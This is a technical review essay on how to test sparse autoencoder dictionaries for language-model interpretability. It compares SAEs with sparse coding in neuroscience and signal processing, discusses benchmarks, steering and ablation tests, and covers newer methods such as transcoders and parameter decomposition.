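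Real activations have no oracle, but researchers could still find out what the soft-frozen atoms learned by training several soft-frozen SAEs from different random starts, subtracting the starting direction from each atom and comparing the remainders. The baseline would be the agreement between fully trained SAEs with different seeds, which share only some of their latents. If the remainders agree about as well, the soft-frozen SAEs have learned much the same directions as ordinary ones, and their good scores are not evidence against learned dictionaries. If the remainders agree no better than chance, the encoder is much more likely to be just choosing from a random dictionary, as Korznikov and colleagues suspect.

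## How should a learned dictionary be tested?

Some random dictionaries scored well partly because the tests were weak. Researchers in neuroscience and signal processing used stronger tests. They checked whether an algorithm could recover atoms planted in artificial data, how compactly a dictionary described new data, and whether it performed a useful task better than simpler methods. A language model also allows a more direct test, because researchers can change an activation and see how the model responds.

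### Recovering planted atoms

A standard recovery test comes from the 2006 paper in which Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein introduced K-SVD. They drew a random dictionary of 50 atoms in 20 dimensions and used it to generate 1,500 signals, each a mixture of three atoms chosen at random. They ran the test without noise, and with noise whose power was a tenth, a hundredth or a thousandth of the signal's. They gave K-SVD the signals and the correct sparsity level, then checked whether it recovered the dictionary.

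One test of K-SVD counted a true atom as recovered if its cosine similarity to the closest learned atom, ignoring sign, was above 0.99. Over 50 repetitions at each noise level, K-SVD recovered more atoms than two other algorithms.

The similarity threshold for counting an atom as recovered matters a lot. A learned atom with cosine similarity s to the true atom leaves 1 − s² of the true atom's squared length unexplained, which is 2% at 0.99, 10% at 0.95 and 36% at 0.8. Researchers testing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have used both 0.95 and 0.8 as thresholds. At 0.8, a feature can count as recovered even if the SAE gets its direction wrong by up to 37 degrees.

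In 2022, the Conjecture team avoided using a threshold by averaging each true feature's best similarity to a learned one. This average has to be compared with the score of random atoms, which varies with the number of atoms and dimensions. At the size of the K-SVD test, 50 random atoms would score about 0.5, while 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions would score about 0.14. Several true features can also have the same best match, so newer benchmarks match features and latents one to one.

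The same team used artificial data to look for signs of success that don't require knowing the true features. Unused latents appeared when the dictionary or the penalty was too large. The reconstruction loss barely changed across the range of good penalties, then jumped. Both signs indicated roughly the right settings, and researchers can check them on a real network. But they are reliable there only if the artificial data resemble real activations.

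### Are the artificial data realistic?

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses much more elaborate data. About two thirds of its 16,384 features are arranged in 128 trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is, and siblings are never active together. Before other adjustments, the most common feature is active in 40% of signals and the rarest in one in 2,000. The average norm of the signals matches that of activations in one layer of Pythia-160M.

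| Test data | Features | Dimensions | Active at once | Dimensions per active feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-SVD, 2006 | 50 | 20 | 3 | 7 |
| Simon and colleagues | 100 | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 23 |

According to Donoho and Tanner's formula, L1 minimisation with the true dictionary and randomly chosen supports could recover most codes with up to about 125 active features at this last size, so the signals probably contain enough information. But none of the five SAE designs fully recovered the features. In the best, a Matryoshka SAE, latents detected their matching features with an average F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for supervised logistic regression. The SAE's average is over latents, so a feature that no latent represents doesn't lower it.

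Part of the shortfall comes from the benchmark's design. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, which makes them prone to feature hedging, as language-model SAEs probably are too. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a design would find the right atoms if it had enough latents for all of them.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test, because an SAE that fails when every signal is a sum of sparse features is unlikely to work on a language model. This argument is fair as long as the artificial data aren't harder than real activations in some other way, and they acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features or how strongly to correlate them. They defend their choices by pointing out that the benchmark reproduces several patterns known from language models, such as Matryoshka SAEs doing well at probing despite poor reconstruction. This makes it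 more credible for ranking designs, though quite different data could produce the same ranking. The benchmark also leaves out curved features, so a good score isn't evidence that an SAE can handle them.

Artificial data are most useful when researchers vary them. Spielman and colleagues mapped the error of dictionary learning across many combinations of dimension and sparsity, which shows where a method begins to fail. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 and, in a separate experiment, the L0 of the SAEs from 15 to 45. With fewer dimensions, the features overlapped more and most SAEs reconstructed the signals less well. The matching pursuit SAE reconstructed them better because it used the overlaps to reduce its error, but its atoms and its latents' firing patterns got worse. In a language model, where the true features are unknown, researchers would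 have seen only the good reconstruction.

### Describing new data

Researchers can also test a dictionary on data whose true atoms nobody knows, by asking how probable it makes signals that it wasn't trained on. This requires a distribution p(z) over codes and a model of the noise. The probability of a signal is then

p(x | D) = ∫ p(x | z, D) p(z) dz

The integral sums over all the codes that could have produced the signal, weighting each by its probability. An ideal compressor uses fewer bits to store more probable signals.

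In 1999 Michael Lewicki and Bruno Olshausen used this method to compare image codes. The integral has no simple solution for an overcomplete dictionary, so they approximated it around the best code. Their learned dictionaries described natural images more efficiently than Fourier and wavelet dictionaries did.

Ten years later, Jan Eichhorn, Fabian Sinz and Matthias Bethge measured how much of the gain comes from oriented filters. They compared independent component analysis, which learns oriented filters from photographs, with principal component analysis, which doesn't. The oriented filters had only a small advantage on all three measures. A two-parameter model with no preferred directions, which described little more than how contrast varies from patch to patch, fitted the photographs better than independent component analysis did.

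The filters weren't overcomplete, so a larger dictionary might improve the description more. But the result shows that atoms can look just like the receptive fields of simple cells and still add little to a description of the data. An interpretability researcher could run the same check by whitening the activations, modelling only the distribution of their lengths, and comparing that model with one based on the SAE. A standard SAE would first need a distribution over its codes.

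Counting bits directly is simpler. Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey proposed this for SAEs in 2024, treating the code as a message used to rebuild the activation. Suppose each coefficient takes 8 bits. An SAE with 4,096 latents and 40 active needs about 320 bits to specify which latents are active and another 320 for their values. An SAE with 65,536 latents and 30 active needs about 372 bits to specify the latents and 240 for their values. Its L0 is a quarter lower, but its message is only about 4% shorter. The dictionary also has to be sent. For a layer with 768 dimensions, at 8 bits per number, the larger dictionary takes 377 million more bits than the smaller one, so the larger SAE saves space only after about 13 million tokens.

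This count penalises dictionaries that lower L0 only by adding latents. On handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues found that the best descriptions used atoms for pieces of pen strokes, rather than whole memorised digits or tiny fragments. But a short description doesn't guarantee the right atoms. If a researcher codes each latent independently, a merged atom for Korean recipes takes fewer bits than separate atoms for Korean and recipes, so the test can favour absorption.

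### Doing a job better than simple methods

The older fields tested learned dictionaries on denoising, where the correct answer is known. Researchers added noise to a clean photograph, tried to remove it, and compared the result with the original. In 2006 Elad and Aharon used the K-SVD algorithm to learn 256 atoms for 8-by-8-pixel patches from the noisy photograph itself, and matched or slightly beat the leading methods. The following year, BM3D, which groups similar patches and filters them together, generally did better. Dictionaries learned with K-SVD also filled in missing pixels better than standard hand-built ones. These results show that learned atoms represent photographs well, but not that the atoms are the parts that make up a scene.

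Activations have no clean original to compare against, so SAE researchers test dictionaries on other tasks. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran eight evaluations on more than 200 SAEs in *SAEBench*. They also explored a description-length evaluation but did not include it in the eight. SAEs that reconstructed activations better did not reliably do better on other evaluations. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight evaluations at common sparsity levels, even though they reconstructed activations slightly worse than some other designs.

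Some of these evaluations have serious problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* examined the two concept-removal tests, which switch off latents. With 500 latents switched off, both tests gave lower scores as SAEs trained for longer. On artificial data, one of the two, spurious correlation removal at its standard setting, ranked the oracle, which has the true atoms and codes, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

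The evaluations are also noisy. The audit ran each one five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, and used the spread to calculate how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable. This threshold was 0.035 for SAEBench's original one-latent probing test. For the other concept-removal test with 50 latents switched off, it was 0.083, when the average score was only 0.094. The audit also compared four similar Matryoshka SAEs, each trained from three seeds, and on several evaluations a different SAE scored best for each seed. Small differences between designs are therefore often meaningless. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs doesn't depend only on the flawed evaluations, though, because they also did best on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's known features.

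The most reliable evaluation in the audit used 113 probing datasets that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They tested whether SAEs help someone who already has good standard tools. For each dataset, they chose the best of five ordinary classifiers on validation data, then chose again with SAE-based classifiers included. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE-based classifier for 14 datasets, but adding these classifiers slightly lowered average accuracy on new test data. SAEs also didn't help on average with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

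The results depended heavily on the strength of the baseline. SAE classifiers won on 2.2% of datasets when they used only the last token of a text, and on 19.6% when they could use all tokens. The latter figure fell to 8.7% once the ordinary classifiers could use all tokens too.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found why some SAE classifiers failed on new data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99 where 0.5 is chance, but scored only 0.64 on French translations. They also used a latent for ungrammatical text to find wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Such errors could be found with logistic regression too, though the latent classified the mislabelled sentences considerably more accurately.

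Scoring below a supervised classifier is only weak evidence that a dictionary is wrong. In *SynthSAEBench*, a dictionary whose latents fired perfectly would score 1, just 0.026 above logistic regression. Even the network's true features might therefore offer little advantage over a supervised classifier when labels are plentiful.

### Can a latent steer the model?

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering. To steer a model, researchers change its activations so that its text expresses a chosen concept. The concepts came from existing descriptions of SAE latents for two Gemma models, so each concept already had a latent. Difference in means, a simple alternative, subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. The table gives scores averaged over four layers. For detection, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steering scores run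 from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Choosing latents with labelled examples closed most of the gap in detection, so bad descriptions were a larger problem there than bad latents. But choosing latents this way only brought SAEs level with counting words, and it didn't improve steering.

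Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench had been unfair to SAEs. They labelled latents with the tags that Stack Exchange users had given their own posts, and kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these latents scored close to LoRA's result in AxBench but below prompting. The comparison with LoRA somewhat favours the SAEs, because the LoRA score came from different concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, perhaps because a tag like "baseball" is easier to follow than many of the old descriptions.

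Better evidence comes from a comparison in which all latents kept their old descriptions. The latents that the method selected steered better than randomly selected ones, so some latents do work as controls despite the low average in AxBench.

Results like these have influenced what laboratories work on. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority. When the team tried to detect harmful intent in user requests, its SAE-based classifiers had performed worse on new kinds of request than linear probes on the raw activations. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (December 2025), a group led by Neel Nanda argued that the attempt to reverse-engineer whole networks had made too little progress towards its near-term goals, and called for a shift to "pragmatic" interpretability. Both posts are about which research is likely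 to be useful soon, and a dictionary could be accurate without being the most useful tool.

### Predicting the effect of a change

A latent can detect Korean even if the network doesn't use the corresponding atom. To test whether the network uses it, researchers have to predict what changing the latent's activation will do, then make the change.

Makelov and colleagues built a supervised dictionary for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Its atoms represented facts that earlier work had found the network uses here, including the two names and their order. For example, the atom for "Mary receives the book" was the average activation when that was true, minus the overall average. The dictionary gave them a realistic upper reference for an SAE.

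They then asked three things of each dictionary:

- If its reconstruction replaces the activation, does the network still favour the right name?
- If only the average activation and the reconstruction error remain, does the network lose this ability?
- Can editing a few atoms change one fact, such as a name, in the way the researchers intended?

The second test detects when a dictionary leaves important information in its reconstruction error. On the third test, some SAEs trained on these sentences did about as well as the supervised dictionary. However, this approach requires knowing in advance which facts matter, and we don't know that for most behaviour.

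Steering with latents and switching them off test different things. Karvonen and colleagues note that steering can work through a few latents even when a concept is spread over many. Switching latents off removes the concept completely only if the researcher has found every latent that carries it. A latent that steers the model towards Korean may therefore be just one of several that carry information about Korean.

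Both kinds of intervention need a matched control, because any large enough change to an activation can disturb the output. If the Korean latent has a coefficient of 8, switching it off moves the activation by 8 along its atom. The control should move the same activation by 8 along another latent's atom.

### A plan for one SAE

Suppose a team has trained a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents on a 2,304-dimensional layer of Gemma-2-2B and believes that one latent represents Korean text. Before testing the claim, the team should write down which results would count against it or against the dictionary as a whole.

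| Check | Comparison | Result that counts against the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Train the same design on artificial data with rare and nested features | Random atoms, which have an average best similarity of about 0.09 | It misses most features as rare as Korean text |
| Train two more SAEs with new seeds | The closest latent in each | No close match fires on the same tokens |
| Repeat the scoring with random baselines | An untrained model, and an SAE with frozen random atoms | The baselines score about as well |
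| Count the bits needed for new activations | Principal components and random atoms, at equal error | The SAE needs as many bits |
| Detect Korean in new text, including unfamiliar topics and Korean in Latin letters | Logistic regression, difference in means, and a search for Korean characters | The latent misses whole topics or responds only to the script |
| Switch off the latent on Korean text | Changes of the same size along 99 other active latents' atoms | Predictions of Korean words suffer no more than with the controls |
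| Steer towards Korean | Difference in means at the same strength, and a random atom | The latent does no better than the random atom |

The team should start with the artificial data, because they also test the evaluations themselves. If an evaluation ranks the true dictionary below a trained SAE, the team should drop it before using it on Gemma.

Korean also has an unusually strong simple baseline, since a one-line program can recognise its characters, so a high detection score on ordinary Korean text proves very little. Korean in Latin letters is a better test if logistic regression can detect it from the same activations. If it can't, the layer may not represent Korean in that form, in which case the latent's failure to activate isn't a fault.

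If the Korean latent were no different from the controls, it would have the largest effect out of 100 in the switching-off test only 1% of the time. The team should also repeat the test on Japanese text. If predictions worsen as much on Japanese, the latent probably represents something broader than Korean.

The results may well be mixed. If the latent passes the switching-off test but has no match under other seeds, the network probably uses information about Korean, but this latent may be only one of several ways to describe that information. If the latent has a match under every seed but switching it off has no effect, it reflects a stable pattern in the activations that the network may not depend on. If the latent's only failure is that logistic regression detects Korean better, the team should use logistic regression for detection but can still keep the latent as a hypothesis about how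 the network works.

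## How far does the comparison with brains and signals hold?

Neurons correspond to different terms of the equation x ≈ Dz in neuroscience and in interpretability. In a sparse coding model of V1, the image is the signal x and the neurons are the code z. In a language model, the neurons' activations are the signal x, and the code z consists of latents that nobody can record directly.

| | Compressed sensing | Model of V1 | Sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a language model |
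|---|---|---|---|
| Signal x | Measurements from a device | Image patch | Activations of one layer |
| Dictionary D | Known, because an engineer chose the measurements | Learned from photographs | Learned from activations |
| Code z | Contents of the original signal | Predicted activity of V1 cells | Latents inferred from the activations |
| Independent check on z | The original signal, in tests | Recordings from cells | None |

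In compressed sensing, an engineer who fails to recover a signal can take more measurements, or take random ones, for which the recovery theorems usually hold. Researchers studying a trained language model have neither option, because a layer with 768 dimensions stays at 768 and its directions were learned by training to predict text. Compressed sensing also usually assumes that the dictionary is known, which *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) calls "unrealistic" for neural networks.

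The comparison with V1 also breaks down when it comes to testing. Sparse coding made predictions about cells that physiologists could record, so its failure to produce the globular receptive fields found in V1 counted against it. No recording can show that an SAE lacks a kind of latent that the network has. In classical sparse coding, the dictionary has to reconstruct the data. Shi and colleagues point out that researchers who fit a dictionary to activations also claim that it identifies an unknown representation inside a trained network.

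### Structure in the data or in the network?

An SAE could describe the activations accurately and still misrepresent the network. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which explain the activations' statistics, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations.

Suppose a network receives two numbers and treats them as independent, but in the data they always fall on a complicated curve. The curve will also appear in the activations, and an SAE will use atoms to describe it, although no computation in the network depends on it.

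In a second example, a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. A dictionary with atoms for blue, red, square and circle needs two active atoms per object. A dictionary with one atom for each kind of object also has four atoms but needs only one active per object. The SAE will therefore learn the second dictionary, even though the network uses the first. If several colours and shapes can be present at once, the first dictionary may be sparser, and a well-tuned SAE would then learn it whether or not the network used it.

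The third example has ten ReLU neurons that together approximate x². The next layer uses only one weighted sum of their outputs, so only one direction in this ten-dimensional space matters. Nothing in the activations marks that direction, and an SAE or principal component analysis will probably return others. A commenter on the post noted that the gradient of the output with respect to the activations points exactly along it. However, this gradient contains information about the next layer, which supports the post's argument that the activations alone are not enough.

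Another commenter replied that in cases like the second, the SAE has found the right features and only breaks them down differently from the network. Apollo Research answered that the same defence would justify studying raw neurons, because every feature is some combination of neurons. The commenter countered that raw neurons make it much harder to see which concepts a network represents, while the choice between "red square" and "red" plus "square" hardly matters, because adding up the effects of red squares and red circles gives the effect of red.

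The choice does matter for new combinations. If a red triangle appears for the first time, a network that reads colour separately can handle it, but the dictionary of whole objects has no atom for it. The examples don't show how often real SAEs fail this way, and the post acknowledges that it has no conclusive argument.

Forum discussions have raised a harder case, in which no single dictionary is right. A network might store facts about a thousand animals and also represent each animal by fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. A dictionary of animals would make the circuits that look up facts simple to describe but the circuits that compare sizes complicated, and a dictionary of attributes would do the reverse.

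### The argument for a weak encoder

Bricken and colleagues addressed part of this problem by using a method no more powerful than the network. They worried that iterative dictionary learning might be "too strong" and recover features that the network cannot access. Exact compressed sensing is NP-hard, they argued, so the network certainly isn't doing it. An SAE's encoder closely resembles a feedforward layer, so it should be about as good as the network at getting features out of superposition.

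The point about NP-hardness is limited because it concerns exact solutions in the worst case. L1 minimisation recovers most sufficiently sparse codes from a random dictionary without solving an NP-hard problem. The comparison with a feedforward layer is more convincing, but a deep network has many such layers in sequence.

Two ReLU layers can detect some atoms that a single threshold cannot. In the earlier example with atoms for Korean, recipes, menus and legal text, no latent with a single fixed threshold could detect menus without false alarms. But if at most two atoms are active and no coefficient is negative, the menu coefficient is exactly the smallest of the three numbers we get by dividing the signal's coordinates by those of the menu atom, (0.6, 0.6, 0.529). A Korean recipe, (1, 1, 0), gives 1.67, 1.67 and 0, so the menu coefficient is 0. A menu with legal text, (0.6, 0.6, 1.529),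 gives 1, 1 and 2.89, so the coefficient is 1. The smaller of two numbers p and q is p − ReLU(p − q), so two ReLU layers are enough to find the smallest of three.

This doesn't mean a language model could run 200 iterations of FISTA. Even LISTA needs 10 to 20 learned layers, which is as deep as many small language models, and those models' layers must also do other computation. The argument for a weak encoder also applies better to the model Bricken and colleagues studied than to most others, because that model had only one feedforward layer and so did almost no nonlinear processing after the activations they decomposed.

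O'Neill and colleagues call the restriction to weak encoders "overly restrictive", because a transformer's activations result from many rounds of attention and feedforward computation. This reason concerns the layers before the activation, so it doesn't address the worry about what later layers can extract from it. They also found that an encoder with a hidden layer gave latents with better descriptions, but this doesn't settle the issue either, since later layers may not use a latent that is easy to describe. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* repeats the argument of Bricken and colleagues but leaves whether it is true as an important question for future work.

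### What do later layers use?

The argument also assumes that the network is likely to use whatever a simple encoder can read. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that makes this doubtful. In a suitable random feedforward layer, a linear readout can detect when any two given features occur together. A probe for "Korean and recipe" could therefore succeed on a layer that never learned anything about Korean recipes.

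Experiments on trained models also show that later layers do not always depend on the information an earlier layer contains. Shi and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues in which switching off one neuron that detects French raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The larger model evidently had other ways to get the information.

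End-to-end SAEs address the gap by training on the model's output. Researchers replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction and penalise any change in the model's predictions. In one case described by Shi and colleagues, an ordinary SAE had 593 latents clustered around a direction of high variance, while an end-to-end version had two. Replacing the values along that direction with values from other text barely changed the output after the first token, so the ordinary SAE had hundreds of latents for something the model hardly used. But when the researchers trained on the output alone, different seeds gave different latents, and the reconstructions affected the output through different computations from the original ones.

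Interventions can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that changing an activation along a direction can have the intended effect even if the network doesn't normally use that direction. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for Korean text and 0 for English, but has no effect on later layers. The second is always 0 in normal use, but changing it would affect later layers. If a researcher copies the component along (1, 1) from a Korean text to an English one, the English activation changes from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The output then changes only because of the second coordinate.

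Stronger encoders have had mixed results. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that on Pythia-160M, interventions generally worked better when Sun and colleagues refined the codes for each input or computed them without an encoder. This is some evidence against the worry about strong solvers. On Gemma-2-2B, though, matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations better than one-pass designs but did worse on sparse probing.

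A more direct test would use tokens where FISTA and the encoder disagree about the Korean latent. It would remove the amount that only FISTA found and compare the effect with that of an equally large change along other atoms. If the removal harms predictions of Korean words more, the network was using something that the weak encoder missed.

### From theorems to a programme

Klindt and colleagues are optimistic about transfer and propose a programme with three steps:

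1. Identifiability theory shows that a trained network represents the variables behind its data up to a linear transformation.
2. Sparse coding recovers those variables from superposition, under conditions given by compressed sensing.
3. Measures of interpretability check the result, since nobody knows the true variables.

For the first step, they cite a theorem that a classifier network's last layer is a linear function of the variables that generated the data, provided the data come from a certain kind of cluster model and training reaches the lowest possible loss. As an illustration, they also show that a vision transformer's activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball add up to roughly its activations for a picture of both. Across ten further examples, this additivity was statistically significant in the activations but not in the pixels.

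Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the first two steps don't yet fit together. The theorem assumes that the layer has as many dimensions as there are variables, but the second step is for layers with fewer. The theorem therefore doesn't establish the linear superposition that compressed sensing would need. They also mention that a layer that only adds up the vectors for blue, triangle, red and square can't distinguish a blue triangle and a red square from a blue square and a red triangle, which is a problem for additive codes in general.

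Some evidence supports the third step. People asked to pick the odd word out of a group chose correctly 57% of the time when the groups came from ordinary word vectors, and 71% of the time when they came from the sparse vectors of Faruqui and colleagues.

But using interpretability to check for the true variables also assumes that mixtures of variables are harder to interpret than the variables themselves. The merged atom for Korean recipes is a mixture of two features, yet it is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues also got similar interpretability scores from trained and random transformers. And O'Neill and colleagues mention a 2023 study of vision networks in which k-means scored higher than SAEs on interpretability. K-means can't represent an elephant and a pink ball as a sum, so if it scores higher, interpretability is a poor guide to whether sparse coding has found the parts.

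Dorrell's theorems in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) transfer more easily to neural networks, because they don't assume that sparse causes generated the data. But they describe the optimal dictionary and can't establish whether its atoms are the network's features.

### Did interpretability overlook neuroscience?

In forum discussions, some researchers say that people working on interpretability often overlook lessons that computational neuroscientists learned with difficulty. Their examples include sparse coding, the geometry of representations, and neurons that respond to several things at once. They argue that knowing this work earlier could have saved the field time. One of them conceded that they had no good resources to recommend and were unsure which ideas would matter next.

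The complaint is only partly fair for sparse coding. Interpretability researchers cited Olshausen and Field from the start, and Bricken and colleagues tried classical dictionary learning before choosing SAEs, partly because the classical methods overfitted. Even some apparent rediscoveries drew on earlier work. The gated SAE resembles classical refitting, and its paper says that conversations about K-SVD inspired part of the work.

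Neuroscientists call a neuron's response to several things mixed selectivity. It resembles polysemanticity, but the two have different explanations, so neuroscience results need care when applied to neural networks. As Shi and colleagues explain, the best-known argument for mixed selectivity is that mixing task variables nonlinearly gives the population's activity more dimensions, which helps a simple readout classify combinations of those variables. The superposition hypothesis is instead that networks fit more features into a fixed number of dimensions.

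Orhan and Ma (2015) found that mixing makes it harder to recover the separate stimuli, but their result doesn't carry over directly to superposition. Superposition relies on most features being absent and on a threshold that removes the interference. In their model, every variable has a value on every trial, and the readouts they analysed don't include a ReLU with a negative bias.

### What scale and access change

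Other researchers put more weight on the large, complete datasets that neuroscientists never had. Berkes and colleagues recorded from ferrets with 16 electrodes, whereas Bricken and colleagues had 8 billion complete activation vectors and thought more data made their features sharper.

Scale helps with some problems more than others. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs did not always need large amounts of data to perform well on the usual measures, but more data made their features more reproducible between runs. Larger dictionaries don't necessarily find more features. Michaud and colleagues warn that the extra latents may instead cover curved features more finely.

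Access to the weights changes the problem more fundamentally. Neuroscientists usually have to infer a circuit from its responses, but anyone with a language model's weights can read every connection. The weights alone are not enough to understand the model, though. One commenter on the Apollo Research post observed that we can't tell from a classifier's weights whether it is safe unless we also have data showing what the two classes are.

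Several newer methods use this access to describe computation as well as activations. A transcoder reproduces what a feedforward layer does. It reads the layer's input x and predicts its output y:

y ≈ D ReLU(Wx + b) + c

This makes it easier to trace how one latent affects another. If a Korean latent has an activation of 8, and its atom has an inner product of 0.3 with the encoder row of a latent in a later layer, the Korean latent directly adds 2.4 to the later latent's input. The 0.3 depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. The calculation treats attention patterns as fixed and describes the transcoder, which only approximates the real layer.

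A crosscoder uses one code for several layers, with a separate dictionary for each. Mathematically, this is ordinary sparse coding on the layers' activations joined end to end. In an 18-layer model, a crosscoder reached a lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, but with a large compute budget it needed about twice as much training computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

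Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. The aim is for only a few components to matter for any one input.

| Method | What it reproduces | What it keeps from sparse coding | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | A feedforward layer's output, from its input | The output is a sum of a few atoms | The code need not reconstruct the input |
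| Crosscoder | Activations of several layers | Each layer's activation is a sum of a few atoms | All the layers share one code |
| Parameter decomposition | The network's weights | A sum of parts, few of which matter at a time | The parts are pieces of weight matrices |

Transcoders and crosscoders retain parts of sparse coding and share some of its faults. Suppose a feedforward layer only rotates a plane, and the data in that plane lie on a curve. A transcoder would still divide the curve into many latents, although the layer applies the same rotation to every point. Apollo Research agrees that the standard versions of both methods have this problem, and was already working on decomposing weights when it published the post.

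The largest test of parameter decomposition that Shi and colleagues describe used a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. When the researchers varied the number of available components from half to four times the main setting, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders trained for comparison, the number of latents in use grew with dictionary size. This is encouraging because it suggests that components split less than latents do when more are available. But a deliberate search found sets of supposedly unimportant components whose removal changed the output drastically. The method also assumes that mechanisms add up in the weights, which is no more certain than the assumption that features add up in the activations.

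### SAEs return to neuroscience

Neuroscientists now use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on brain recordings, where the activity of neurons is the signal to explain, as it is in a language model. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes a convolutional SAE called DUNL, which models a neuron's activity as a few short response patterns, each placed at the times when it occurs. DUNL works on single trials of single neurons. Dopamine neurons respond both to how valuable a stimulus is and to how noticeable it is, and DUNL separated the two responses.

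Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, used a TopK SAE on a transformer trained on recordings from the visual cortex of 256 mice. The transformer identified a moving pattern's direction and its flicker rate with about 45% accuracy each. Accuracy stayed above 40% with the SAE inserted, while chance was 12.5% for direction and 20% for flicker rate. A typical SAE latent responded to about 40% of the combinations of direction and flicker rate, compared with 90% for a typical unit of the original transformer. Switching off the latents for one variable made the transformer worse at processing that variable.

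These latents describe the transformer's activations, so they are one step further from the brain than DUNL's response patterns. Comparing them with random atoms would show how much of their selectivity comes from TopK itself. Ba asks whether the components that DUNL and SAEs extract are the true ones. He suggests that neuroscience and interpretability should both study puzzles and games, because the rules narrow down the algorithms that a brain or a network could be using.
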